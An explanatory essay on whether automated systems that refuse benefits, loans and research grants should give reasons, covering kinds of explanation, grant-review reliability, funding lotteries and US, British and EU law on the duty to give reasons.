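# Should AI systems that allocate funding be able to explain their rejections?

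## What does it mean for an AI system to reject an application and to explain why?

Public agencies, lenders and research funders use software to check, score and sort the applications they receive. Some of these programs compare a form with a list of conditions. Others use past cases to estimate how an applicant will turn out, and the newest read the text of an application and write an assessment of it. In March 2025, a British minister told Parliament that 58 automated processes at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which is responsible for most state benefits, had handled a total of 44.46 million claims, according to an article that year in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*.

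Many people these systems turn down want to know why. The law gives some of them a right to reasons, and that right differs between benefits, loans and grants. What counts as a good answer also varies, partly because the three are awarded on different principles, and partly because people use "explanation" for several things that a single statement rarely achieves together.

### Three refusals

Suppose a retired tenant in England with £17,000 in savings claims Housing Benefit, a payment from the local council towards rent. She is one of the limited group who have been able to make a new claim since 1 July 2026. The Citizens Advice page *Check if you can get Housing Benefit* gives the savings limit as £16,000, except for people who get the guarantee part of Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners. She does not get it, so the council's software refuses her claim. The other conditions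 are similar. On its *Housing Benefit* page, for instance, Cambridge City Council warns people who live in a close relative's home, and most full-time students, against claiming. A benefit like this is an entitlement, which means that the state owes it to everyone who meets the conditions and one person's successful claim does not reduce another's chance.

A borrower asks a bank for a personal loan. He has a stable job, an income of 900 euros a month and two recent defaults, meaning debts he failed to repay on time. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) use an invented applicant of this kind in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*. Their model puts his risk of not repaying at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the bank refuses anyone above 0.6. Nobody owes him a loan, and he has broken no eligibility rule. The bank refuses him because of a prediction about whether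 he will repay, based on how earlier borrowers with similar records behaved.

A biomedical team asks a research funder for money to study a rare muscle disease. The funder has 300 proposals and can pay for 30. A language model ranks them all, and only the top 100 go to scientific reviewers. The team's proposal ranks 140th, so no scientist reads it. Because the applicants compete for a fixed budget, the funder would have to reject 270 proposals even if all 300 were excellent.

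These differences determine when a refusal is a mistake. A wrong rejection, or false negative, is the refusal of an application that the funder should have accepted under its own criteria. If the tenant receives the guarantee part of Pension Credit and the software missed it, anyone with her file can easily show the error.

The borrower's case is less clear. If his credit file lists somebody else's default, the bank has misapplied its own test. But even if every figure is right, an accurate default risk of 0.8 means that one in five applicants with his score would have repaid. The bank will never find out which ones, because it did not lend to them. It rejected those applicants wrongly if its criterion is repayment, rather than the score that is meant to predict it.

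The rejection of a grant proposal is not evidence that the funder made a mistake. It was a mistake only if the proposal was better, by the funder's own criteria, than one that was funded, and reviewers can disagree about that even after careful reading.

### Rules, scores and language models

The oldest kind of system consists of coded rules. Officials write down the conditions, programmers turn them into software, and the software applies them to each case. This helps explain a rejection, because someone can trace exactly which condition the applicant failed. But the rules can still be wrong or incomplete. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, points out that programmers sometimes mistranslate a policy, or make policy themselves by settling its ambiguities. The chapter also retells the case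 of a system for allocating state-funded carers, which had a field for foot problems. An assessor entered that one person had none, because that person was an amputee. The software worked as designed, but the form had no place to record the amputation.

A statistical scoring model uses features, which are single pieces of information about an applicant, such as income or the number of recent defaults. A computer works out from many past cases how much weight to give each feature, and the model then combines an applicant's features into one number, the score. To turn the score into a decision, somebody has to choose a cut-off, the value that separates acceptance from refusal. Some of these models are short formulas that a reader can check by hand, but others, such as large neural networks, involve so many steps that nobody can follow the calculation by reading it.

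Barocas and his co-authors distinguish models that reproduce earlier human decisions from models that predict an outcome. A bank could train the first kind on its loan officers' past approvals and the second on its borrowers' repayments. The first kind inherits the officers' prejudices along with their skill, and it may match their decisions on quite different grounds. In the chapter's example, an essay-grading model that rewards sophisticated vocabulary may agree with teachers fairly often without assessing whether an essay makes sense. In *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook that grew out of work with 13 research funders, Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues (2025) warn that a model trained on a funder's past projects will probably do badly with radical new ideas.

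Language models, the third kind, take the application itself as input, together with instructions in ordinary prose, and generate text such as a grade, a recommendation or a page of criticism. Nobody has to decide in advance which features count, which makes these systems suitable for research proposals but also makes it harder to say what a verdict was based on. If a funder asks the model for its reasons, the model generates more text, and whether that text matches whatever produced the verdict has to be tested by experiment.

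One system can refuse an application and a different one can explain the refusal. Language models increasingly write the explanations people receive when coded rules have turned them down, as Arunkumar V (2026) notes in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*. A rule could refuse the tenant, for example, and a language model that had no part in the refusal could write the letter explaining it.

### Who makes the decision

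Any of these systems can play a small part in a decision or a large one.

| Role | What the system does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Checking eligibility | Compares the facts on the form with fixed conditions | The body that set the conditions; the software applies them |
| Flagging | Picks out applications for closer attention | The member of staff who examines the case |
| Scoring against a cut-off | Gives each application a number that falls on one side of a line or the other | Whoever set the cut-off, unless staff reconsider individual cases |
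| Ranking | Puts the applications in order | The people who choose how far down the list to go |
| Deciding alone | Issues the acceptance or refusal with nobody looking at the case | No individual; the organisation answers for the result |

Triage, which often combines several of these, sorts applications so that some fail immediately, some advance and some get closer human attention. In the grant example, the language model only ranked the applications, and the funder's staff set the cutoff at 100. For the team in 140th place, the effect was the same as if the model had rejected it.

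Tajouri and colleagues distinguish a decision, which allocates something, from a recommendation, which a person may follow or ignore, and they observe that most decision tools only recommend. The distinction is sound, but it can hide how little the person adds. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores to lenders, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the rules on automated decisions can cover the score itself when the lender "draws strongly" on it (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*). A refusal does not become a human decision just because a bank employee signs whatever the score implies.

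Flagging can be harmful even though a person examines every flagged case. Since about 2022, the DWP has used a flagging model trained on past fraudulent claims for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The model gives each new claim a risk score, and staff review those above a threshold. The model does not refuse claims, but it determines who comes under suspicion. *Counsel* reports that the department's own analyses found statistically significant disparities in referrals by age, nationality, reported illness and couple status. If staff turn down a flagged claim, the claimant might reasonably ask for an explanation of both the refusal and the extra scrutiny.

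When software decides alone, it is easy to lose track of who is responsible. British law has allowed computers to make social security decisions since 1998, on the presumption that a human remains responsible for the computer. In practice, according to Barocas and his co-authors, the decision often seems to come from no one, and the applicant has nobody to argue with.

Research funders have mostly kept AI out of these stronger roles. Newman-Griffis and colleagues found funders using it to check eligibility, match proposals with reviewers and look for overlap between proposals. They suggest that the distinction between administrative work and judging a project's content might still determine where AI use is legitimate. Most funders prohibit AI in scientific triage, according to *Navigating AI in funding* (2026) by DORA, an initiative to reform research assessment. Most would therefore not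 yet permit the system used on the muscle-disease proposal. That may change. In *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, Stanford Impact Labs, a research funder, reports a trial in its own review process in which AI supported decisions on par with those of human reviewers at a tenth of the cost. Because the trial compared AI with human reviewers, it could not identify good proposals that both would miss.

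### Four things called an explanation

An applicant who asks why they were rejected may get a general account of how the system works, including the kinds of data it uses, its purpose and which features usually count most. In the invented credit model, recent defaults move the score most across all applicants, followed by income and then job. *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*, an influential paper on European data protection law by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, distinguishes this kind of account from an explanation of a specific decision and notes that the two differ in timing. A bank can publish a general account before anyone applies, but it can normally explain a particular refusal only after making it, unless the model is simple and disclosed in full, so that applicants can work out their own results beforehand.

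A faithful explanation accurately states what made the system reach this decision about this person. Tajouri and colleagues explain the borrower's result as a sum. The model's average output is 0.4. His two defaults add 0.3, his low income adds 0.2 and his stable job subtracts 0.1, which gives 0.8. Such a breakdown is easy to produce in a toy example, but for a complicated model the method that produces it may be an approximation, and the explanation is then only as faithful as that approximation.

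A justification, by contrast, shows that the decision was right, or that the rules permitted it, whatever caused it. Miller (2017) makes this distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of social-science research on explanation, where a justification explains why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe how anyone reached it. Górski thinks refused borrowers need a justification. He argues that people expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not a report of which neurons fired, and that a bank should offer the same instead of a table of weights.

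Researchers disagree somewhat about what makes a justification succeed. Tajouri and colleagues say the recipient should come to find the decision acceptable, while the philosophers Muralidharan and Savulescu require an understanding of why the decision is correct. The second standard is safer because people can be persuaded by bad reasons. A justification also does not show whether the stated reasons were the real ones. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) separates three questions about the record of a decision: whether the reasons are specific enough to use, whether they are true of what happened, and whether the decision was right. A false record passed every automatic check he built for such records.

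Finally, an applicant may want advice on what to change. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. Some counterfactuals are true but useless. In Górski's example, a 55-year-old learns that the bank would have approved a 50-year-old applicant. Recourse is limited to changes the applicant can make, such as cancelling a credit card, that would turn the refusal into an acceptance.

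Suppose the bank now writes to the borrower that it refused him mainly because of his two recent defaults. This explanation is faithful, since nothing else about him added as much to the score. It is a poor general account of the model, because it does not tell him what else the model uses or how it would treat somebody with no defaults and a lower income. It also does not justify the refusal. Tajouri and colleagues imagine an applicant who replies that his defaults came from a short period of ill health and that he has since repaid everything on time. The bank's sentence gives him no reason why the defaults should outweigh the repayments. It is also useless as advice, because he cannot undo a default.

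Other true answers would be inadequate in different ways. "With 100 euros more a month you would get the loan" could be excellent advice, but it leaves out the defaults, the largest single reason for his score. If the bank cites a policy against lending to anyone whose debt-to-income ratio is above 45 per cent, it may fully justify the refusal, even though the model never calculated that ratio. If it sends him a list of features with their average weights, he has a sound general account of the model but must guess which features led to his rejection.

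Even with coded rules, an explanation can give one real ground for refusal and leave out another. In one of Arunkumar V's test cases, a family applies for public housing in the United States with assets above the $100,000 limit. The family also owns a home fit to live in, and either fact alone bars it. A language model given the rules correctly explained that the assets were too high, but it did not mention the home. If the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would be refused again for owning the home. The same could happen to the retired tenant. If she also lived in a close relative's house, a letter about her savings would be accurate, but the council would probably turn her down again once they had fallen below £16,000.

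## Why should people who are refused money be given reasons?

Refusing applications without explanation saves a funder time and avoids disputes. The four main arguments for giving reasons are that it exposes mistakes, makes the people who decide more careful, helps applicants plan, and treats them as people who can answer back. None of these arguments applies equally well to benefits, loans and grants.

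### What reasons do

The argument from error is that applicants can help catch funders' mistakes if they are given reasons. An applicant usually knows her own circumstances best and has the strongest motive to check them, but she cannot check a ground she has not been told. So a funder that wants to refuse only the right people should state its grounds. If the council tells the retired tenant that she has £17,000 in savings and does not get the guarantee part of Pension Credit, she can see at once whether either point is wrong. She could not do this if the letter only called her ineligible. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, a philosophical defence of such a right, cites a complaint of this kind from Indiana's pilot to automate welfare eligibility. Claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature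 was missing.

The case for giving reasons is clearest for benefits, because claimants often have the evidence to prove that a refusal was wrong. Borrowers and research teams can point out factual errors, such as a mistake in a credit file or a reviewer's misreading of a budget. But a borrower cannot prove that he would have repaid the loan, and a research team cannot prove that a reviewer was wrong to find its idea dull.

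A true and relevant fact may be of little use to a rejected applicant by itself. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people don't have a father who could do this, and would not know what the test was meant to predict or whether it did so. Vredenburgh therefore thinks applicants need to know the rule behind a decision and the main reasons for having that rule, as well as the evidence about themselves.

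One argument for giving reasons is that it disciplines the decider. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer, in *Giving Reasons* (1995), points out that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. If a bank tells a borrower that it refused him because of two recent defaults, it implies that two recent defaults count against anyone. It then has to treat the next such applicant the same way or explain the difference. A decider who must state reasons therefore has less room for whim or prejudice, which is partly why US law makes lenders explain refusals of credit.

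This applies to all three kinds of funding, though it constrains a grant panel less. A panel that criticises a vague budget commits itself to counting vagueness against other proposals, but not to rejecting every vague one. Software applies the same rule to everyone whether or not it gives reasons, so the people who need discipline are those who chose the data, the target and the cut-off. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, point out that statistical models can rely on patterns that are real but make no intuitive sense. Describing such a pattern accurately does not help a reader judge whether it is a reasonable basis for refusing someone, so they argue that developers should also document why they built the model as they did.

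Vredenburgh's case rests largely on planning and accountability. Some institutions control goods that people cannot reasonably do without, so the people subject to them need to be able to influence the rules, adapt to them and challenge mistakes. Vredenburgh calls these abilities informed self-advocacy. Opaque decisions take them away, and explanations restore them without overburdening the institutions. If these premises hold, people have a right to explanations.

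To plan for a loan application, borrowers need to know what lenders reward and what generally makes people more likely to repay. A detailed account of one past refusal may tell them neither. Planning matters a great deal for credit, because people build a credit record over years. It matters less for a benefit with published conditions, unless those conditions are hard to follow. For competitive grants, Vredenburgh suggests that fairness requires only that applicants be about equally well placed, not that they reach any particular level of understanding.

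The last argument, that giving reasons shows respect, would hold even if reasons never changed a result. Vredenburgh opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero is executed without learning the charge. Part of the horror is that nobody treats him as someone who might have a reply. For Schauer, giving a reason shows respect because, unlike a bare order, it opens a conversation. Selbst and Barocas likewise list dignity and autonomy as grounds for explanation, separate from its usefulness. This argument is strongest against the state, since the tenant cannot claim Housing Benefit anywhere else. The borrower can try another bank, although this helps less if every bank buys the same credit score. A research team that spent weeks on a proposal also has some claim to reasons, but it seems fairly modest.

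### Costs and alternatives

Giving reasons takes time, and the most useful reasons tend to take the longest. Vredenburgh presents this as a dilemma. A short, general explanation is cheap but may not help the applicant, and the tailored explanations that might help would be too expensive. She proposes that decision-makers describe their rules in general terms and that applicants have free access to experts, such as caseworkers, who can explain how the rules apply to them.

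She supports this with an Australian scheme that accused welfare claimants of owing money. Its software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights, which produced false debts for people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could contest their debts without knowing how the software had handled their own file. The example is a good one, but the fault there lay in the rule. If the rule is sound and the council's software has missed one tenant's Pension Credit, no general description will reveal the mistake, so the tenant needs to know what the council believed about her.

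Vredenburgh accepts that some systems are too complicated for even a general description to be accurate. For high-stakes entitlements, she would rule out procedures that people have no opportunity to understand. For other benefits, such as a competitive job, she would allow rougher explanations. She considers credit closer to a high-stakes entitlement, noting that US law treats it that way. She adds that exact explanations matter less where lenders use a variety of scoring models.

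Other philosophers doubt that there is a general right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, thinks the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

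Checking outcomes is a good way to decide whether to keep a system, because it can reveal problems that individual explanations miss. If a lender refuses one ethnic group more often than that group's repayment record warrants, no single refusal letter will show this, and Vredenburgh herself notes that discrimination is hard to detect in one case. But a council could have an excellent overall record and still be wrong about the tenant, so checking outcomes is a poor way to answer someone who has been refused.

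### The proposal in 41st place

Suppose a funder can pay for 40 projects and a proposal ranks 41st. The proposal may have no fault worth reporting. The funder can list the weaknesses that reviewers noted, but some of the 40 winners probably had similar ones. An honest funder would say that 40 proposals ranked higher and the money ran out.

Even that assumes that the ranking means something. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by recreating the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. An application's result appeared to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), by members of the same team, reports agreement between individual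 reviewers of 0.08, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Discussion raised agreement within a panel to 0.67, but agreement between panels after discussion was −0.05, no better than chance.

*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes one of the researchers as saying that each reviewer was consistent, but that there was "no consistency in how different people translate the number of weaknesses into a score". If so, a reviewer's written list of weaknesses can be sincere and still not explain why the proposal was rejected.

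The experiment was a hard test because NIH had eventually funded all the applications, some only after revision, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains. Reviewers might do better when applications vary more in quality. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Average reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications themselves, ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. That is much better than chance but below 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability. Stable differences between reviewers, such as habitual harshness or generosity, accounted for only 3.1 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

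Reviewers also disagree more about strong proposals than weak ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund the weaker applications 81 to 82 per cent of the time, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the time for the best ones. A funder can therefore explain with some confidence why a weak proposal failed, but with much less confidence why a stronger one just missed.

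One exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European Union fellowships and related grants, which found high agreement among reviewers. But if reviewers agree that nearly all proposals are good, they still cannot tell which ones should be funded. In a later round of the EU's postdoctoral fellowships, only about 5 per cent of proposals fell below the quality threshold of 70 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent in previous years. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, attribute the change to applicants writing with language models. The timing is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

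### Drawing lots

Some funders have responded with partial randomisation, in which reviewers remove the proposals that are not good enough and the funder then draws lots among some or all of the rest.

The Volkswagen Foundation, a large private German funder, introduced a partial lottery in 2017 for a scheme to support risky ideas. A panel chose the strongest proposals for half of the money, and the foundation drew the other winners at random from the remaining acceptable ones, according to Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*. The Swiss National Science Foundation has combined a statistical ranking with a lottery since 2022, according to the University of Zurich's *Rethinking the research funding allocation process*. *Research funder's handbook*, by Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues, also describes schemes at the Austrian Science Fund and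 the Health Research Council of New Zealand.

Since 2022, the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small research grants by a draw among applications that pass a quality check. About 60 per cent pass, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In the 2025–26 round, the academy made 244 awards and reported a success rate of 19 per cent. If the usual share passed the check, roughly 500 of those proposals lost the draw.

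A lottery can be fair when several people have about equally good claims to something that they cannot all have. The academy can still give reasons when it refuses a proposal by lottery, even though nothing about the proposal explains why it lost. It can say that the proposal met the standard, that there were more such proposals than grants, and that the draw went against it. That explanation is complete and faithful, and it also justifies the refusal if the lottery was fair. Few conventional rejections can be explained in a way that is both faithful and a justification. The academy's chief executive told Times Higher Education, in *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), that early-career researchers seemed to find it easier to tell their departments that they had passed the quality test and lost the draw, though he called the evidence anecdotal.

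Bendiscioli and colleagues report that unsuccessful applicants to the Volkswagen Foundation did not know whether the reviewers or the draw had eliminated them, and that the foundation thought this would spare them stigma. But it also deprived them of useful information. A team that failed the quality check should probably rewrite its proposal, while one that lost the draw could reasonably submit the same proposal elsewhere.

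Critics of lotteries object that science should reward merit and that lotteries damage trust in expert judgement. Roumbanis (2023), in *New Arguments for a pure lottery in Research Funding*, instead wants to drop the expert screening altogether, which would save more work but also end feedback. The argument for lotteries does not extend to benefits. Housing Benefit is an entitlement, so a draw among eligible claimants would wrong everyone who lost. The argument also does not help a bank that regards one applicant as a much worse risk than another.

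### A double standard?

If human reviewers are this inconsistent, it may seem unfair to expect more of machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people often hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. When a loan officer refuses an application, we accept an explanation based on what she believed and was trying to achieve, and they think we should accept explanations at a similar level from an automated system.

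Psychological studies have found that people's explanations of their own decisions are often wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked to explain the choice. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and the researchers then secretly swapped the photographs. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In many of the other cases, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down.

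In *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005), participants assessed a man or a woman for the post of police chief, a decision somewhat like allocating funds. They tended to treat whichever strengths the man had as the ones that mattered for the job, and could then sincerely cite those criteria as their reasons. A written reason from a human decider therefore doesn't prove how the decision was made.

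This supports part of the charge, since it would be a double standard to demand a complete account of a model's internal workings while accepting a paragraph from a loan officer. But that doesn't make a false paragraph acceptable from either of them. If people are unreliable, that is at least as good a reason to check their explanations more carefully as it is to check automated ones less.

There are also good reasons to require more of software than of people in some respects. A fault in a widely used model affects everyone who applies, while a reviewer's odd habit affects only the proposals she reads. Software is also easier to test. A bank can rerun its model with the defaults removed and see whether the score changes, but it cannot make a loan officer forget the file and decide again. Vredenburgh concludes that the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for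 people, partly because explanations of algorithms can be cheaper to produce.

### How people react to reasons

Good explanations can make bad news easier to accept. *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) studied factories whose owner temporarily cut pay by 15 per cent. Theft rose less at the plant where managers explained the cut fully and with evident regret than at the one where they said little. The study cannot separate the effect of the information from that of the sympathy.

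People sometimes accept a reason that gives them no information. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment in which a researcher asked people who were about to use a photocopier to let her go first. When she had five pages, 60 per cent agreed without a reason, 94 per cent agreed when she said she was in a rush, and 93 per cent agreed when she said only that she had to make copies, which told them nothing new. When she had 20 pages, 24 per cent agreed whether she gave no reason or said she had to make copies, and 42 per cent agreed when she said she was in a rush. People seem to examine reasons more closely when more is at stake, so an empty explanation might work less well on someone who has just been refused a loan.

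Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test with meal-recommendation software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones, but the study had only 30 participants and did not involve refusing them money. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) did include an imagined loan refusal in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. The style of explanation made little difference to whether people thought a decision just, unless the same person could compare several styles, which a real applicant normally can't do.

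Misleading explanations can be more persuasive than accurate ones. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a bail model that used race and gender, then wrote explanations that matched its outputs without mentioning either. Participants with legal training were far more willing to trust the model after reading these explanations than after reading one that mentioned race and gender. They were judging whether to use the model rather than receiving its decisions, but an applicant would have even less chance of noticing the omission.

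Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of how good an explanation is. A good explanation of a correct refusal might well lead the applicant to accept the decision, but an equally good explanation of a mistaken one should make her less willing to accept it, because she can see the mistake. A funder that tested its letters only by counting complaints would come to prefer the ones that best hid its errors. It would learn more by showing people a mixture of correct and mistaken refusals and measuring how often each kind of letter helped them tell the two apart.

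## What reasons must public bodies give when they refuse or withdraw money?

If the retired tenant asks her council for a written statement of why it refused her Housing Benefit, the regulations require the council to provide one. The team with the muscle-disease proposal may have no such right, even if its funder is a government agency. Neither British nor American law has a general rule that public bodies must explain every refusal. Legislatures and courts have instead created duties to give reasons one area at a time, and these duties are strongest where people depend on the money and already have a legal claim to it.

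The duty to give reasons falls on the public body, whatever tools it uses. An agency that buys software must still give the reasons it had to give before, though it may find this harder.

### Stopping welfare payments

The leading American case, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), began when New York City stopped several residents' welfare payments. Recipients could object in writing beforehand but could not appear in person until the money had stopped. The Supreme Court held that this violated the Constitution, which forbids states to take someone's property without due process of law. The Court treated welfare as a kind of property because everyone who qualified was legally entitled to it.

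The Court required reasons at two stages. Officials had to tell recipients in advance why they proposed to stop the payments, so that recipients could prepare an answer and give it in person. The decision-maker then had to state the reasons and the evidence for the decision, but did not have to write a full legal opinion. All this had to happen before the payments stopped, because someone with no other income might have nothing to live on while fighting the case.

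In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge, whose disability benefit had stopped, wanted the same kind of hearing. The Court refused, and set out three factors that American courts still use to decide how much procedure a person should get: the private interest at stake; the risk of losing it by mistake under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Because disability benefit did not depend on poverty, the Court assumed that Eldridge could wait for a hearing more easily than a welfare recipient could. It also thought that medical reports made mistakes fairly unlikely and that hearings for everyone would be expensive. The first assumption was questionable, because, as Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent, the family had lost its home and furniture and had to sleep in one bed.

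However, officials had sent Eldridge their reasons by letter and invited him to reply in writing before they stopped the benefit. The decision therefore narrowed the right to a hearing but left the right to an explanation largely intact. The three factors also tend to favour explanations of automated refusals. A written reason adds little burden if the system can produce one, and letting people check the decision helps more when the system makes more mistakes. But a court cannot weigh the system's error rate if nobody has measured it.

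These protections don't cover a person who merely hopes for money, because *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) limited due process to people with a legitimate claim of entitlement. The Supreme Court has never settled whether someone applying for a benefit for the first time has such a claim, but lower courts have often said yes. In *Kapps v. Wing* (2005), a federal appeals court held that applicants for help with heating bills did, and that New York's notices had to show how officials had calculated the award. Without the figures, applicants could not tell whether they had anything to dispute. A research team competing for a limited number of grants would find it much harder to show an entitlement, because the funder can refuse a proposal that meets every condition.

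### Grounds given at the time

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 also requires federal agencies to give prompt notice when they refuse a written application. Under section 555(e), the notice must include "a brief statement of the grounds for denial" unless the refusal is self-explanatory or confirms an earlier one.

The statement can be very brief. In *Tourus Records v. DEA* (2001), the Drug Enforcement Administration refused to let a company contest a seizure without paying a bond, and told it only that its evidence of poverty was inadequate. The appeals court called this a conclusion rather than an explanation, but let the refusal stand because an official had set out the actual reasons in an internal memo.

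The memo counted because it dated from the time of the decision. Under the rule in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court judges an agency's action on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted, and government lawyers cannot later defend it with better ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganisation. The commission relied on principles from earlier court decisions, but those decisions did not support it. Its lawyers later cited the commission's experience of regulating such companies, but the Supreme Court would not consider that argument and sent the case back. The commission made the same decision again on the new grounds, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

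A person who wins under *Chenery* may therefore get only a better-explained refusal. The rule is still valuable because it gives agencies a motive to work out their reasons before they act. It also creates a problem for an agency that uses one model to refuse an application and another to explain the refusal. Unless the second model can draw on a record of what the first one did, its letter arguably gives a reason invented afterwards, even if it goes out the same day.

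The reason an agency gives when it makes a decision can also be false. Courts usually take an agency's stated reasons at face value, but in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) the Supreme Court did not. The government said it wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting-rights law. The Court found that the evidence did not match this explanation, called the reason contrived and sent the decision back to the agency. This is about as close as American administrative law comes to requiring agencies to give their real reasons.

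### Britain and the European Union

Under English law, a public body does not have to give reasons for a decision unless an exception applies. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, lists the main exceptions in *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers. A statute may require reasons, courts usually imply a duty to give them where the decision resembles a judge's, and fairness may require them in the circumstances.

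Benefits mostly come under the first exception. The Housing Benefit regulations let the tenant ask for a statement of reasons, and the Universal Credit rules do the same for decisions that carry a right of appeal.

The best-known case on fairness is *Doody*, which the House of Lords decided in 1993. The Home Secretary set minimum terms for murderers serving life sentences, with advice from the judges. The Lords held that he had to tell each prisoner the substance of that advice and explain any departure from it. Otherwise a prisoner could not know whether there was a mistake to challenge. The Home Secretary had to show, in a phrase that Sales quotes, "how his mind is working". That standard is awkward to apply to a scoring model, although the officials who chose the model can still explain why they chose it.

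A case about research money had the opposite outcome in the same year. In *ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery*, a funding council had rated the institute's research 2 out of 5 without giving reasons, and the rating cost the institute about £270,000. The court accepted that giving reasons makes decision-makers concentrate and can alert people to a legal flaw. But it also found that giving reasons can burden decision-makers, present a divided panel as unanimous, and require experts to put into words value judgements that may be inexpressible. It concluded that a purely academic judgement did not need reasons unless the result looked aberrant.

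The evidence on grant reviewers gives this decision some support. If panels disagree as much as they seem to, there may well be no single reason for a middling rating. But that disagreement also makes the rating more likely to be wrong, which is a reason to want some way of checking it. The decision also relied on the special character of expert academic judgement. A funder that let a language model produce the rating would have a weaker claim to that protection, since no academic would have judged the work.

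Where a duty to give reasons exists, *South Bucks v Porter* (2004) sets the standard. The case concerned a planning inspector who had let a Romany woman in poor health keep her mobile home on protected land. The House of Lords said that reasons can be short, but they must be intelligible and show what the decision-maker concluded on the main disputed issues. They must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker misunderstood the law. They should also allow a refused developer to judge the prospects of a different application, which is close to a requirement for recourse. But a challenger has to show that inadequate reasons caused real harm, and in *Porter* the court found the inspector's reasons adequate.

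European Union law has the broadest wording. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration, includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions". It makes no exception for grants, so the European Commission must give reasons when it rejects a research team's application. The article applies only to the EU's own institutions and agencies. National authorities must follow a similar general principle when they carry out EU law, but a German or Spanish funder spending national money is mainly subject to national law.

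### When a formula decides

In the United States, some of the most important rulings on automated decisions concern home care for disabled people. Idaho's Medicaid programme, which is public health insurance for people with low incomes, used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Around 2011 many budgets fell, and the notices did not properly explain why. When lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union asked for the formula, the state at first called it a trade secret.

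In the resulting case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an appeals court in 2015 upheld an order that stopped the state from cutting budgets without adequate notice. In 2016 the trial judge held that the formula itself was too unreliable to satisfy due process. The state had discarded most of its historical records as incomplete or faulty, then fitted the formula to the rest. An accurate notice listing every answer on the assessment and its effect on the budget would not have fixed that fault, but the dispute over inadequate notices exposed the formula to scrutiny.

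In 2016 Arkansas adopted the system whose form had no place for an amputated foot. Its algorithm replaced nurses' judgement of how many hours of care a person needed. It sorted people into groups with fixed hours, and some people with severe disabilities lost a large part of their care. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order blocking the new method because the state had probably not given the public proper notice of the change. The ruling concerned how agencies make rules and did not address what they must tell an individual. The dispute also revealed that the software mishandled cerebral palsy, which had reduced some people's hours.

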